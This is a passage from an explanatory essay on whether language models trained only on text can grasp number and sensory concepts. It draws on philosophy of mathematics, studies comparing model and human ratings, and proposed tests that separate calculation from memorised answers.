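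In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick proposes that researchers compare the representations of grounded and ungrounded systems. If they find no measurable difference for a concept, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for it. In a related experiment, *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traced how models link words to information about their surroundings. The link formed mostly in the models' middle layers, although nobody had trained them specifically to make it. But because these models had received information about the surroundings, the result shows only that they can use it and leaves open whether they need it.

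### Numbers as positions in a pattern

The octopus would have a better chance of learning what "seven" means than what "coconut" means. In a 1965 article, *What Numbers Could Not Be*, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf considered the idea that numbers are sets. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in at least two ways. One defines 3 as {0, 1, 2}, which has three members, and the other defines it as {2}, which has one. Both definitions give the same arithmetic.

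Benacerraf concluded that 3 cannot be either of these sets, since there is no reason to prefer one to the other. All that matters about 3 is how it relates to the other numbers, such as coming after 2 and before 4. This view, which philosophers call structuralism, treats numbers as positions in a pattern. If it is right, a learner who knows the whole pattern is not missing some further object called three. Coconuts are different, because someone could know every relation between "coconut" and other words without ever having encountered one.

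Arithmetic in text also narrows down what each number word can mean. Suppose a learner knows the order of the words but not which sizes of set they name, and let f(n) be the size it assigns to the nth word. For the additions it reads to be true of real sets, its assignment must satisfy

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

This leaves only assignments of the form f(n) = c × n. If c is 2, then "one" means a pair and "two" means four things, and "one plus one is two" still comes out true, because two pairs make four. Multiplication rules this out, because it requires

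f(a × b) = f(a) × f(b)

When a and b are both 1, this gives c = c × c, so c must be 1. "One times one is one" would be false if "one" meant a pair. Only the ordinary meanings make all the sums and products true, provided the learner knows what "plus" and "times" do to sets of things. Text does not guarantee that the learner knows this, but it contains many word problems about apples and coins that connect those words to sets of things.

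The meanings of number words also change less with context than those of most words. Unlike "the tall one", which can refer to different people in different contexts, "three plus four" has the same value in every text. Xie and Alanwar describe a formal argument by William Merrill and others that a learner can reproduce the meanings of some languages from true statements alone, if each expression keeps the same value wherever it appears. This can become impossible when values change with context.

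A text-only model encounters exact quantities directly, in the narrow sense that text contains things to count. Its input never includes a red object, but a list of seven names is itself a set of seven things. The line lengths that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks are also quantities in the text itself.

However, a learner could know the pattern without being able to apply it. Letters of the alphabet also have fixed positions, and someone can know that G comes between F and H without using it to say how many spools are on a table. People who use number words apply them to sets, so a learner who knew only the positions would lack part of the concept those people have. Pal notes that philosophers still disagree about whether order or the size of sets comes first in the foundations of arithmetic. A model that had learned only the count list would lack the ability to match sets, which the Pirahã have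 to some degree without a count list.

### What text leaves out about a flower

Colours, smells and movements are harder to learn from relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that a model trained on text can recover the main geometry of colour, such as which colours are close to one another. A model could learn this without learning what any colour looks like. But they also cite experiments in which models needed only a few examples connecting words to the world to align the rest of their structure with it, so models may learn much of even these concepts from text.

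*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,400 words. The models answered the same questions as the people, such as how exciting a flower is, how much one experiences it by smelling, and how much one experiences it through actions of the torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

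People also disagree with one another, so the researchers used the agreement between two people as a benchmark. The table shows the number of question types for which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Not about senses or movement | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
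| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Every model did worse on questions about the senses and movement. Models that had learned from images gave answers closer to people's on questions related to vision. But images can't fully explain GPT-4's lead, because it also did better than GPT-3.5 on questions unrelated to the senses, and it led Gemini, which had learned from images too. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so the pattern is more informative than the scores.

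None of the questions was about number, and they measured whether a model could predict human ratings, not whether it had the experiences behind them. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how much people experience things by sight initially had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, or practically none, although the model can take images as input. After further training on English speakers' ratings, its correlations were above 0.8 for seven of eleven senses and types of movement. This training taught the model more about how people answer such questions without giving it any new senses.

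The improvement carried over from English to Dutch. But a version trained on similar information in a question-and-answer format improved much less at giving ratings, and on five of the eleven scales it did not improve at all. A model can evidently learn to give human-like answers in one format without being able to use the same information in another.

Abstract concepts are not always easy to learn from text. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that 21 models listed for abstract concepts with those people listed in earlier experiments, and reports a large and consistent difference. People draw on feelings and social experience when they think about many abstract concepts. Number is probably easier to learn from text than a concept like "justice" because the relations between numbers, such as those in a multiplication table, are so exact.

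### Telling understanding from mimicry

*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) quotes a description of language models as "a kind of universal mimic" that imitates whatever its training contained. The paper objects that the description also lists abilities, such as explaining jokes and writing code on request, that are hard to explain as imitation of a style. Researchers can test whether a model is repeating remembered answers about number, the simplest form of mimicry, by giving it problems it cannot have seen.

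There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so a model could have read them all. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to add two ten-digit numbers. Even if a model had trained on ten trillion tokens and each token had been a different one of these sums, it would have seen only about one in eight million of them. A model that reliably gets randomly chosen sums of this size right must therefore be calculating. It could still be following rules about digits that it cannot connect to sets of things, so to show understanding it also needs to succeed in other formats.

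Wrong answers also do not necessarily show that a person or model lacks a concept. Pirahã adults who stamped too many times and small models that could not produce zero may still have had the concept, and models that miscounted a puma's legs may have relied on prior knowledge.

Xie and Alanwar tested for reliance on prior knowledge by changing the wording of a question while keeping the picture the same. They recoloured objects in photographs, so that a banana might be purple, and asked six models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" Using the word "banana" made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour in the picture. The picture was the same both times, so the extra mistakes must have come from the word. Researchers could test number the same way by asking how many legs "the puma" has and how many "the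 object" has.

Pal's definition of a counting practice provides a stricter test. A practice qualifies if it gives two sets the same label exactly when they match one to one. A model that meets this standard should use "seven" for seven dots, seven taps and a list of seven names, but not after someone adds one more. It should also keep the label if the items move or disappear from view.

Even this ability has parts that can develop separately. Pal cites a 2014 study by Véronique Izard and others in which three-year-olds understood that two large sets still match after someone rearranges one of them. The children failed when the task required reasoning about adding, removing or replacing an item. The Nicaraguan homesigners, by contrast, knew when removing an object had changed the number. A test that combined these abilities into a single score would hide this difference between the children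 and the homesigners.

The table applies four criteria to numerate adults, two kinds of people who lack part of the ability, and the leading models of 2026.

| | Child who only recites | Pirahã adult | Numerate adult | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | Grabs a handful when asked for four | Matched new rows of up to ten in one village | Can count any set, given time | Name numbers in invented languages; the best count up to about 150 dots |
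| Transfer between formats | Cannot connect recited words to objects | Estimates once a set is hidden | Connects words, numerals, sounds and objects | Good between words and numerals, unreliable with photographs |
| Successor rule | Knows the next word but not that it means one more | Untested | Knows that every number has a next one | Use the rule in mathematical proofs |
| Internal mechanism | Probably a memorised sequence | Pairing and estimation, judging by errors | Usually silent counting, sometimes an imagined abacus | Mostly unknown; researchers have traced addition in older or smaller models |

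The entry on proofs refers to mathematical induction, a proof technique in which someone shows that a statement is true of the first number and that, if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. Zeng and colleagues note that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since solved much harder problems. It would be strange to say that such systems cannot use the successor rule, but they learned from more than text.

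The column for models also combines results from different systems. Claude Opus 4.8 named the numbers in the invented languages and Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the dots, while the best-understood mechanisms come from models such as GPT-J. A fair comparison with a person would give one model all four kinds of test.

Of the four criteria, the internal mechanism is the hardest to interpret. Examining it can show that a model computes answers instead of looking them up, which correct answers alone may not show. Piantadosi and Hill argue that researchers can find out what a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another. But an unfamiliar mechanism is not evidence that a model lacks understanding. People who calculate with an imagined abacus use a very different method from people who count silently, and both groups understand the numbers.

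An experiment could test more directly whether text gives a model a concept of number that it can apply to things. Researchers could train a model on text alone, connect it to a network that processes images, and teach it to label images of one, two and three objects with the right number word. They would then test it on images of four to ten objects. A second model would get the same image training, but the text it learned from would contain nothing about number except the order of the number words. If only the first model could label the larger sets, it must have learned something from the text about how number words apply to things, beyond their order. If both failed, the image network might have been unable to separate the objects.
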